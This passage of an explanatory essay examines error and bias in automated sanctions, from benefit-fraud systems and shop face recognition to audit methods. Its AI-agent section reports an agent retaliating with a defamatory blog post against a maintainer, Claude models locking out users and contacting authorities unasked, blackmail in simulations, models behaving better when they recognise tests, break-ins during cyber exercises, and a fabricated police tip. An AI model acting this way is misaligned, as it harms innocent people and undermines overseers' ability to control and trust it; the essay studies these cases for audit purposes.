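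As with Meta's bans, a high share of innocent people among the accused isn't enough to show that MiDAS singled out the honest. We also need to know what share of all claimants were cheating. If 3% were, accusing people at random would have been wrong 97% of the time, so MiDAS did slightly better than chance. If 10% were, random accusations would have been wrong 90% of the time, so MiDAS did worse than chance and its targeting slope was positive. The review covered only people MiDAS had accused, so we can't use it to work out the share of cheats among all claimants.

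Averaging put people who found a job soon after claiming at particular risk. Someone who truthfully reported no earnings for six weeks and then worked for the rest of the quarter would appear to have hidden income during those six weeks. Accurate reports also produced discrepancies in Robodebt.

Lawyers and journalists exposed the errors before the state's review. In 2016, the state auditor found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency had said the previous autumn that employees would start checking the system's findings. The state agreed to broader reforms in 2017 and to a $20 million settlement in 2022. The state also awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan.

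### Child benefit and missing return flights

The British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), says its staff made every decision to suspend child benefit in 2025. But a match with travel data led staff to open an enquiry, and they suspended payment as soon as they opened it. The match therefore nearly determined the suspension, though not the final decision on whether the family was eligible.

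According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), claimants generally have to live in the UK, so the Home Office looked for people whose flight records suggested an absence of 12 weeks or more. The records came mainly from details that airlines submit before departure, so they included people who never boarded. They also left out journeys home by ferry or train.

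Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal in 2023 but cancelled it because of a serious illness. Two years later she received a letter about the trip, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*. Another parent, Simon Pilbrow, flew from Heathrow to Vienna and back to Heathrow five days later. HMRC still told him it had no record of his return and stopped his payments, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. People who flew from Northern Ireland and came home via Dublin and the land border could also appear never to have returned.

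HMRC had known that the data were unreliable. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first dropped cases where they found signs that the claimant was still employed in Britain. They then suspended 3,656 claims, of which 61% proved ineligible. The pilot began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and about 1,400 of them lost payments despite being eligible, a false positive rate of roughly 0.7%.

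For the full rollout, HMRC used temporary staff and considered the employment check too complicated for them to carry out at the start. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, a change that HMRC noticed only later. For travel to most European countries, claimants received a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. HMRC suspended 23,794 claims in about three months. By April 2026, it had classed 38% as ineligible and 59% as eligible, with the rest undecided. The comparable pilot figures, which count cases dropped because of employment records as eligible, were 54% ineligible and 46% eligible.

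Both percentages are imperfect measures of who was eligible. HMRC stopped the benefit of people who didn't reply, so the 38% may include eligible families who never saw the letter or gave up on the form. HMRC also began accepting explanations by telephone without documents, so the 59% may include people who weren't eligible. The National Audit Office thinks the telephone option probably made it easier to qualify, which could explain part of the difference from the pilot.

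Travel data did help HMRC find ineligible claims. Of the families it flagged, 38% were ineligible, while fraud and error of every kind account for only about 2% of child benefit spending. The targeting slope was clearly negative, but HMRC still suspended payments to about 14,000 eligible families. Cancelling a holiday is neither better nor worse conduct than taking one, so these errors were miscalibrated sanctions rather than antisocial targeting. The match justified a letter asking where the family lived, but HMRC suspended payments before reading the reply.

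HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, and based on the pilot it expected £14 in savings for every pound spent. The auditors encouraged HMRC to keep trying new methods, but criticised it for removing a safeguard without formally assessing the risk and with nobody in overall charge.

HMRC learned of the problem from journalists, members of parliament and a surge in telephone calls, although the number of formal complaints about child benefit had not risen. After checking employment records, it restored 5,327 payments and apologised. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. HMRC resumed the travel-data checks in March 2026 with only 50 new cases a week. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before payments stop, staff check employment records first, and the travel data include ferries and trains.

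### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model, trained on earlier cases, to score applications for childcare benefit. Officials examined the applications with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

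The model selected people for scrutiny, but officials imposed the penalties. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and for years officials and courts interpreted the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share lost the entire benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove a contribution of €100 might have to repay all of it, the same amount as someone who had invented the childcare. Officials also labelled many parents as fraudsters and refused them manageable repayment plans.

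Selecting foreigners is discrimination rather than antisocial targeting, because nationality isn't conduct. The all-or-nothing rule was a severe form of miscalibration. Parents with perfect paperwork still escaped the penalty, but after a small mistake, a parent's otherwise honest conduct no longer reduced it.

The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, though that total doesn't give a false positive rate. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years exposing it. The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing interpretation in 2019. A parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The government promised each victim at least €30,000.

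### Smart Check: a test before full use

Amsterdam tried to avoid another such scandal when it built Smart Check, a machine-learning model for welfare applications. The city tested the model for bias, published information about it and gave journalists access to the results. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model calculated a score from 15 pieces of information, none of which was nationality or gender, and sent applications scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. A flag didn't stop anyone's benefit, but investigators could ask for bank statements and visit homes.

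The city trained the model on its own past investigations. As described earlier, this risks copying past judgments and giving the model a narrow view of the population. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients.

The following table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The rate for applications that needed investigation is calculated from the other figures Lighthouse Reports published.

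| Applicant | Flagged when no investigation was needed | Flagged when one was needed | Targeting slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 26% | 44% | −0.19 |
| Not Dutch | 44% | 59% | −0.15 |

In both groups, the model was more likely to flag problem applications than sound ones, so the slopes are negative. But it was as likely to flag a foreigner with a sound application as a Dutch applicant whose application needed investigating.

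The size of the bias depended on the measure used. Amsterdam compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, which was 18% for foreigners and 14% for Dutch citizens. The gap was much wider in the false positive rate, which is the share of people with sound applications who were flagged. That was 44% for foreigners and 26% for Dutch citizens. Among flagged applicants, however, 40% of Dutch citizens had sound applications, compared with 33% of foreigners. All of these figures depend on the city's judgement of what needed investigation, which it admitted was partly subjective.

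The city then gave different weights to the training cases, and most of the bias against foreigners disappeared. But when it used the corrected model on real applications between June and August 2023, Dutch applicants were now more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also increased the number of investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them. The city stopped using it that November.

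Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Part of the poor performance probably came from the threshold, which was too low for a population with far fewer suspicious cases than the training data. Raising it would have reduced false flags but might not have removed the new bias. Smart Check is the only one of these benefit systems whose operator abandoned it after running its own tests, before it became a scandal.

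### Were human caseworkers better?

Agencies often answer criticism of their software by pointing out that people make mistakes too. These cases allow four comparisons. Each uses a different measure, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

| Place | What was measured | With the new system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Fraud findings later judged wrong | 93% without staff involvement | Lower but still significant with staff |
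| Australia | People contacted who turned out to owe nothing | About 20% | 17% to 26% in earlier manual reviews |
| United Kingdom | Child benefit enquiries into eligible claims | At least 59% | About 50% in HMRC's other enquiries |
| Amsterdam | Flags that led to a justified investigation | Little change | Caseworkers' own selection |

The agencies are partly right. Half of HMRC's ordinary child benefit enquiries found nothing wrong, as did around 60% of those for its former tax credits. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, though apparently less likely to wrongly investigate foreigners than Dutch citizens. A new system with the same error rate as the staff it replaces isn't necessarily worse for the average person investigated.

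An automated system may still be worse for everyone else, because it can investigate many more people. Robodebt planned about 39 times as many reviews as the manual process. The new procedures also left out things caseworkers could do, such as asking an employer for payroll records or recognising that someone with a regular British salary probably hadn't emigrated. Michigan is the only case here where a review separated findings made with and without staff. Those made with staff were more accurate, though this may partly reflect which cases they handled.

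### Face recognition at the shop door

Retailers use face recognition to keep out people they suspect of theft or violence. Software compares each customer's face with a watchlist and alerts staff when it finds a match. Staff may then follow the person, ask them to leave or call the police. The software uses machine learning, but employees usually decide whom to put on the list.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used such a system in some of its shops from 2012 to 2020. In a complaint published in December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. The watchlist contained tens of thousands of people, and many of the photographs were poor images from security cameras or employees' phones. Staff followed and searched customers, accused some in front of others, and in one case stopped an 11-year-old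 girl.

The FTC said that Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor tracked false matches afterwards, so no overall error rate exists. It also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had piloted the system in a limited number of shops and stopped years before. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and the models built from them, and banned it from using face recognition for security for five years.

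A more recent trial, in 25 New Zealand supermarkets, did produce figures. The country's Privacy Commissioner reported in June 2025 that the stores had scanned faces about 226 million times, often scanning the same person more than once. The software raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches. The other 534 were about one in every 420,000 scans but 31% of alerts, so if staff had removed everyone the software identified, almost a third of the removals would have lacked a confirmed match. The Commissioner found that the trial complied with privacy law, partly because of safeguards such as human checks and the rapid deletion of other customers' images.

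A human check at the door can't correct a mistake in the watchlist. In 2025, the BBC reported that two shops in Manchester had told Danielle Horan to leave after a face-recognition alert. The software had recognised her correctly, but someone had put her on the watchlist for allegedly stealing about £10 worth of toilet paper. After she repeatedly asked for an explanation and supplied evidence, the company that ran the watchlist confirmed that she had paid for it.

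Paying didn't protect Horan, but nothing suggests it made her more likely to be listed than a thief would be. Honest customers who shop often can still face a greater risk, because each visit is another chance of a false match. At one false match per 420,000 scans, that risk would be tiny for most people, but much higher for someone who closely resembles a person on the list. If someone is wrongly listed, better software would only exclude them more reliably.

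## Reports of AI agents acting against people unasked

Meta, HMRC and Rite Aid all chose to use software to enforce rules, but AI agents may act against someone when nobody has asked them to enforce anything. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task largely by itself, for example by running commands, sending emails and filling in forms.

There are at least three possible explanations when an AI agent acts against someone unasked. The agent may have reacted to a refusal as a person with a grudge might. It may have played a character described in its instructions. Or it may have enforced a rule that it had misunderstood or had no authority to enforce. These explanations can overlap, since the instructions may describe a character who bears grudges, but they call for different remedies. Rewriting the instructions should stop an agent that is only playing a character,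 but not one that attacks critics regardless of its instructions.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the code under the project's policy on AI contributions. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking his character. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of posts about the case, Shambaugh says the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

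The agent linked to its post in the matplotlib discussion, where people reacted badly. It later published an apology but left the attack online. Six days after the attack, the person who had set up the agent came forward anonymously. Shambaugh asked that person to shut the agent down, and its account on GitHub, the site where it submitted its code, became inactive.

Shambaugh was upholding his project's rule, which makes him a cooperator. If the agent attacked him because he had refused its code, it was retaliating, whether or not it had anything like feelings. A blog post can damage a person's reputation if readers believe it, even though it can't suspend an account. About a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

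### Did a person order it?

The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator reported answering its messages in five to ten words, often telling it to respond however it liked. The operator also said they did not order the attack or read it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally.

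GitHub's records partly support this. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but an operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any point. Similarly, the post's style can show that a language model wrote it, but not whose idea it was. According to a comment by the agent, its operator stepped in only after the attack, telling it to stop arguing with maintainers. But the agent also claimed to have deployed itself, so its statements are weak evidence.

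The agent's later behaviour is more informative, because it apologised and attacked nobody else, whereas an operator who wanted to cause trouble would probably have continued. But the operator is anonymous, could have invented the whole account, and has not explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. These odds are one person's judgement, though he has examined the evidence closely, and they leave a 25% chance that a human decided to attack him.

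Whether the operator ordered the attack matters a great deal in judging whether AI systems retaliate. If the operator did, the grudge was a person's, as when scammers use mass reporting against someone who exposes them. Shambaugh argues that the answer matters little to future victims, because harassment has become easy either way. The operator's messages and the model's full logs from those first eight hours would probably settle the question.

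### A character, a grudge or a rule

The operator also published the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that the agent reads at the start of each session. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to be an asshole, not to stand down when it was right, and not to let humans or AI intimidate it.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, and no order to create conflict like the one the simulated agent Anchor received before it attacked agents that had reported it. A stubborn, outspoken character could plausibly have written the attack, so role-play is a good explanation. But it is also easy to reach in hindsight, because the file's line about not being an asshole would have explained a polite response to the refusal just as well.

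The agent may have written part of the file that described its character. The file included an invitation to edit it, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up the attitude there. Dated versions of the file would show when each line was added, and Shambaugh had asked for this history before the operator came forward.

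The attack also fits a grudge, since it followed the refusal and named the person responsible. However, an agent trying to get its code accepted may attack whoever is blocking it for that reason alone, not to retaliate. An attack from which the agent had nothing to gain would be evidence of a grudge. The apology counts against a lasting grudge, although the agent starts each session afresh and could only hold a grudge that it had saved in its files.

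The post also accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI contributors, as if he had broken a norm of judging code on its merits. On this reading, the agent was enforcing the wrong norm, because matplotlib's maintainers are entitled to decide whose code they accept.

Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by rerunning the case many times with one detail changed. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation.

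| Change to the case | Grudge | Role-play | Misplaced enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a neutral personality file | Still attacks | Stops | Still attacks |
| The maintainer refuses another agent's code | Stops | Probably stops | Still attacks |
| The maintainer refuses the code because of a bug | Still attacks | Still attacks | Stops |

One rerun would prove little, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so the researchers would need to know which model wrote the attack.

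### Claude locks out and reports its users

Anthropic's Claude models have acted against people who appeared to be doing something seriously wrong. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes simulated tests in which the model had access to a command line, found evidence of its users' wrongdoing, and was given an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". It frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. With subtler instructions, its actions were similar but somewhat less extreme.

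In one test, the model managed information for a simulated drug company and found a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. It had instructions to follow its conscience even if that conflicted with routine procedures. The user had asked it only a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed a summary of the evidence to regulators and a news organisation.

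A grudge is a poor explanation for the report, because nobody had refused or criticised the model. The closest laboratory parallel is third-party punishment. The model's behaviour is consistent with role-play, because the instructions described a character with a conscience, and with rule enforcement, because the model reported what looked like a real violation.

Other results in the system card show that these models readily took on characters from both their instructions and their training text. When a system prompt cast early versions of Opus 4 as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they placed simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identities. Anthropic says the final version very rarely does such things. An early version also sometimes reasoned like the misaligned AI in experiments Anthropic had published, because its training data included about 150,000 transcripts from them.

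If the reports and lockouts were role-play, they should mostly disappear when testers remove the instruction to act boldly. If the model was enforcing a rule, they should continue, and it then matters how often the model gets the facts wrong. Anthropic says this kind of intervention is perhaps appropriate in principle but warns that it could misfire if the model has incomplete or misleading information. To measure that risk, testers would need to include innocent users, such as a manager whose suspicious-looking deletions follow a lawful schedule for destroying old files. A lockout would also harm an innocent user sooner than a report, which an investigator can dismiss.

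Anthropic used a classifier to count drastic actions in 414 simulated conversations, meaning surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 with Claude Opus 4, 45 with Sonnet 3.7, 42 with Sonnet 3.5 and 36 with Sonnet 4. The differences between Opus 4 and the two older models could be due to chance, although Opus 4's actions were often more extreme. The count includes drastic actions of any kind, not only lockouts and reports.

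Opus 4's 58 cases are 14% of its conversations, but that isn't an estimate of how often it would act this way in ordinary use. In these conversations, another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour and could write the model's instructions or the start of its answers. Anthropic calls its choice of scenarios largely arbitrary and notes that a model can't report wrongdoing in a scenario that contains none. Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative than the totals.

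### Evidence from newer models

Tests of related behaviour in newer models have had mixed results. Some earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in simulations. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this to online text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival, and that the company said it had fully removed the behaviour from newer models. In effect, Anthropic's explanation is that the models were role-playing villains from stories in their training data.

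But good results in such tests may not carry over to real situations, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it withheld full results for scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Its stated reason, quoted by Willison (2025), was that the model had often remarked that it was being tested. Framing is particularly relevant here because it would get an innocent person punished.

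In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models pursued their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or steer a human coworker. Anthropic wanted to give developers concrete failures to measure, such as altered records and hidden code changes. The case studies show that newer models sometimes take harmful actions unasked, but they don't show models punishing people for refusing or criticising them.

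In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's testing partner had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) considers the possibility that the models believed the targets were fictional. To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

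The belief that nothing was real therefore can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. The model may still have been role-playing in a broader sense, because it was trying to complete the exercise it had been given. Researchers could use the same kind of edit to test whether a model still locks out its users when it has good reason to think they are real people.

### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action it found.

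The model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the website contained no description. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

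The best explanation is mild role-play, in which the model filled in a witness form as a witness might. Anthropic similarly thinks the model was only producing example content, though it says its view may change. The empty contact fields support this, since someone who wanted to mislead the police would probably have given more useful false information. The incident was neither retaliation, since nobody had refused the model anything, nor enforcement, since the model had no evidence against anyone and accused nobody by name.

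Anthropic could test its role-play explanation by looking at how the model filled in other forms. If the model made up equally plausible content for product reviews and lost-property reports, the murder was incidental. The explanation would be less convincing if the model mostly chose forms that could get someone into trouble.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence doesn't explain the tip, because nothing had blocked the model. It fits the matplotlib attack better, since that agent had its code rejected and may have tried another way to get it accepted.

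The police website marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. A more convincing tip could have wasted their time or cast suspicion on an innocent person who lived nearby. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

### Why single incidents give no rate

As with the complaints about Meta's bans, we can't calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many opportunities agents had to act this way. For the matplotlib attack, the opportunities would include every time a maintainer refused an agent's code, and maintainers have no reason to write about a refusal if nothing happens afterward. The number of incidents is also uncertain, because others may have gone unnoticed, as the police tip did for more than two months.

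Even when both numbers are known, the rate depends on what counts as an opportunity. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. The model was given a hacking challenge and internet access, without cyber safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence of how it behaves in an office.

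Anthropic's own search for break-ins produced very different figures. The table uses the counts from Anthropic's September report, which did not cover the institute's tests.

| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents found | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search, where internet access seemed possible | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Wider search, with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
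| Wider search, all transcripts | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The wider search found the same three incidents and a fourth that the first search missed. The rate falls mainly because the larger totals include many transcripts in which the model had little or no chance to break into anything.

None of these figures measures retaliation. To measure it, researchers would need to count the occasions when someone refused, criticised or reported an agent that was able to retaliate, and find the share in which it did. As with the attacks in the simulated town, they would also need to compare these agents with similar ones that had met no opposition.

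## Audit tests for wrong targets, retaliation and excess

Incident reports leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong, but an operator's records usually include them. An auditor with access to those records can test separately for antisocial targeting, retaliation and miscalibration. Each test uses a different comparison, so a system can pass one and fail another.

### Wrong targets

To find out whether better conduct brings more sanctions, an auditor takes a random sample of the people under the system, whether or not it sanctioned them. Independent graders judge how well each person kept the rules, and the auditor fits a straight line to the results:

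sanctions per opportunity = a + b × conduct

Here b is the targeting slope, and a is the sanction rate when conduct scores zero. An opportunity is any occasion when the system could have sanctioned the person, such as a post, a claim or a visit. We divide by opportunities because the most helpful people are often the most active. If a forum member posts 1,000 warnings about scams and the software removes 1% of them, that member has ten removals. A scammer who posts ten times and has 60% removed has only six. A count per person would make the software look antisocial, although it is sixty times as likely to remove one of the scammer's posts as one of the warnings.

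The grades must not come from the system. For example, a forum might have 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules. Its software removes 20 of those (20%) and 270 of the 900 harmless ones (30%), so the true slope is +0.10 if compliance counts as one unit of better conduct. The table shows what an auditor would find with different graders.

| Source of the grades | Removed, if graded a violation | Removed, if graded harmless | Slope |
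|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect graders | 20.0% | 30.0% | +0.10 |
| The software's own verdicts | 100.0% | 0.0% | −1.00 |
| Staff who see the verdict and give in to it half the time they disagree | 79.5% | 16.8% | −0.63 |
| Staff who don't see the verdict and make random mistakes on 10% of posts | 25.0% | 29.9% | +0.05 |

Random grading mistakes shrink the slope towards zero but don't change its sign. Graders who defer to the software, however, can make a system that punishes good conduct seem to work well. Official records carry the same risk. Robodebt recorded debts against people who never answered its letters, so an auditor who treated every recorded debt as real would have found the scheme almost always right.

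A straight line can also hide what happens to the best-behaved people. In the Czech experiment, for example, the top contributors received more punishment than those just below them. An auditor should therefore also calculate separate sanction rates for the top tenth and for people who report violations or warn others about them.

Amsterdam came closest to running this test on a live system when it checked Smart Check for bias, although the city's own staff judged which applications needed investigating. Teo measured slopes in language models, but only in a game. For moderation on large platforms, the test remains a proposal.

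### Retaliation

A test for retaliation needs a comparison over time. The auditor finds people who appealed, complained or criticised the operator, and matches each of them with someone who did not but had similar conduct, activity and earlier sanctions. The measure is

retaliation gap = (complainers' sanction rate after − before) − (matched people's rate after − before)

Suppose the complainers' rate rises from 1.2% to 1.9%, while the matched people's rate rises from 1.2% to 1.4% because the operator has tightened its rules. The gap between the two groups is then 0.5 percentage points.

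The main danger is that complainers differ from their matches in ways the records don't show. Someone who loses an appeal may get angry and post insults, which are real violations, so graders should judge conduct after the complaint as well as before it. The timing of appeals could also hide retaliation. People usually appeal just after a sanction, when their sanction rate is unusually high, and that rate will tend to fall whatever the operator does. The best matches for them are people who received the same sanction in the same week and did not appeal.

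Some penalties for complaining are lawful. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. According to BCLP, a law firm, qualified staff must supervise this step. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, counted 1.65 million such suspensions by very large platforms in the second half of 2025, about 92% of them at YouTube. YouTube reversed its original decision in only 9.6% of the complaints it decided. These figures could mean that its users file many unfounded complaints, or that YouTube dismisses sound complaints and then penalises people for making them. Because YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, only independent graders could tell the difference.

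A paired test can isolate the effect of the complaint. The auditor submits the same case twice, once with a complaint in the person's history and once without, and calculates

effect of the complaint = (pairs sanctioned only with it − pairs sanctioned only without it) ÷ all pairs

The complaint should concern something irrelevant to the case, such as long waiting times. A complaint that the agency has the wrong address is new evidence and should change the result. The version without a complaint needs a neutral entry of about the same length, such as a question about opening hours, in case the software reacts to any extra text. The auditor should also submit some identical pairs to see how often the result changes by chance.

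A paired test covers only the software. If complainers fare worse in the records but the software treats both versions alike, the cause may be poor matching or the people who choose whom to investigate or add names to a watchlist. The Royal Commission criticised an Australian minister for using benefit recipients' information against critics, and a paired test of the averaging rule would not have detected that conduct.

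None of the platforms, agencies or shops described earlier is known to have published a retaliation test of either kind, so both are proposals.

### How many cases a retaliation test needs

Most systems sanction only a small share of people in any month, so a retaliation test needs a large sample. To compare two groups with sanction rates p₁ and p₂, the auditor needs roughly

cases in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

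The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are the same. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

Suppose 1.5% of complainers are sanctioned, compared with 1.0% of matched people. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.024675 ÷ 0.000025, or about 7,700 cases in each group. With groups that large, the auditor would still expect only about 116 sanctions among the complainers and 77 among the others. With 1,000 people in each group, the auditor would expect 15 and 10, and the test would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. A small audit that finds no retaliation is therefore weak evidence that there is none. If complaining doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 people in each group would be enough.

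Paired tests can need fewer cases because the two cases in each pair differ only in the history. If 0.6% of pairs led to a sanction only with the complaint and 0.1% only without it, about 2,200 pairs would be enough to detect the same difference of half a percentage point. The auditor can reduce this number further by choosing cases close to the threshold, where a small difference can change the decision, but the result then describes only borderline cases. If the software produces a score, comparing scores needs even fewer pairs.

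If complainers are badly matched, a larger sample won't fix the comparison. With millions of records, even a trivial difference between complainers and their matches becomes statistically significant, so the auditor should report the size of the gap as well as whether it passes the 5% level.

### If the system recognises the test

A model may recognise an audit test and behave better during it. This problem led Anthropic to withhold some of Claude Haiku 4.5's results. A made-up complaint from a made-up user may be easy to spot, and an operator could program its software to treat known test accounts leniently.

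The comparison of matched people mostly avoids this problem, because it can use decisions that the system made before anyone planned an audit. For a paired test, the auditor can replay real past cases and change only the history. The best design would use live cases. The operator would hide the complaint history from the software for a random half of the people who had complained, then compare sanctions in the two halves. Every case would be real, so the model would have no test cases to recognise, and random selection would remove the need for matching. The test would still need about 7,700 complainers in each half to detect the difference in the example.

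This design can hide useful history, such as evidence that an earlier sanction was a mistake. The operator could instead hide only the fact that the person complained and keep what the complaint established.

### Excess

The frequency and the severity of sanctions need separate checks. For software that scores cases, the auditor groups cases with similar scores and calculates

calibration gap = average predicted probability − share that graders judge to be violations

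Among posts that the software scores at about 0.8, graders should find that about 80% break the rules. The auditor must check this for each offence separately, because errors for different offences can cancel out. Suppose three quarters of the posts scored at 0.8 are suspected spam, of which 95% really are spam, and one quarter are suspected threats, of which only 35% really are threats. The overall share is 80%, but nearly two thirds of the people accused of making threats did not make them.

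To check whether penalties match the seriousness of offences, graders first rank the offences without seeing the penalties. The auditor then takes pairs of cases in which one offence is clearly worse and counts how often the lesser offence received an equal or heavier penalty. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefit would have failed this test, although anyone could have seen the problem by reading the rule. Case records are more useful when staff have discretion or when penalties build up through strikes. A heavier penalty for a repeat offender may be reasonable, so the auditor should check whether the earlier strikes were correct and then compare people with similar histories.

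Graders also need a random sample of cases that the system left alone. Take again the platform with a million users that sanctions 6,000 rule-breakers and 19,800 innocent people, and misses 4,000 rule-breakers. Suppose blind graders, who don't know what the system decided, examine 1,000 sanctioned users and 1,000 others. They would find about 767 innocent people in one sample and 996 in the other. Scaling each share up to the size of its group gives the false positive rate:

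wrongly sanctioned ÷ (wrongly sanctioned + correctly left alone) = 19,800 ÷ (19,800 + 970,300) = 2%

An auditor could not tell from the sample of sanctioned users alone how many violators the system missed. Even with both samples, the estimate of missed violators would be based on only four people, so the share of violators caught could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 85%. Grading 20,000 unsanctioned users would narrow this to about 55% to 66%. An auditor can save work by oversampling people whose scores fell just below the threshold, as long as the calculation gives them less weight.

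Operators have run parts of this test on live systems. HMRC's pilot began with a random sample of child benefit claimants, Michigan re-examined the cases of people it had accused of fraud, and Meta grades samples of its own removals. None of them had independent graders judge both sanctioned and unsanctioned cases without knowing what the system had decided.

### If the graders share the bias

Hiding the system's verdict doesn't help if graders make the same mistakes on their own, as Meta's reviewers might with counter-speech.

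In benefit cases, documents can often show whether a sanction was correct, as employer and bank records did in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. In content moderation, auditors can write test cases to which they already know the correct answer. HateCheck did this with sentences that condemn hate. Such cases measure whether the software can make a distinction, but not how often real users' posts require it.

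For real posts, the auditor can use separate panels that include members of the groups concerned, as Chance and Chang did for reclaimed slurs, and calculate the slope for each panel. If the slope is positive for every panel, shared prejudice is an unlikely explanation. If the sign differs between panels, they disagree about what the rule means, and more data won't resolve that.

### Why successful appeals don't measure the error rate

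Platforms already publish the share of appeals that succeed, but this can differ from the error rate because people choose whether to appeal. The table compares two imaginary platforms and assumes that every appeal is decided correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful sanctions | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Appeals from innocent people | 2,000 (40% of them) | 3,000 (10% of them) |
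| Appeals from guilty people | 1,900 (2% of them) | 7,000 (10% of them) |
| Successful appeals | 51% | 30% |

Platform B makes six times as many mistakes but loses a smaller share of its appeals. It could lower that share further by making the appeal form so tedious that innocent people give up.

In real appeals, a platform's second review may also be as poor as its first, and some users win because the platform never sent the evidence. The EU figures show how much the result depends on what is counted.

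| Source and period | Decisions counted | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, first two years of the DSA | 165 million appeals to the platforms themselves | 30% |
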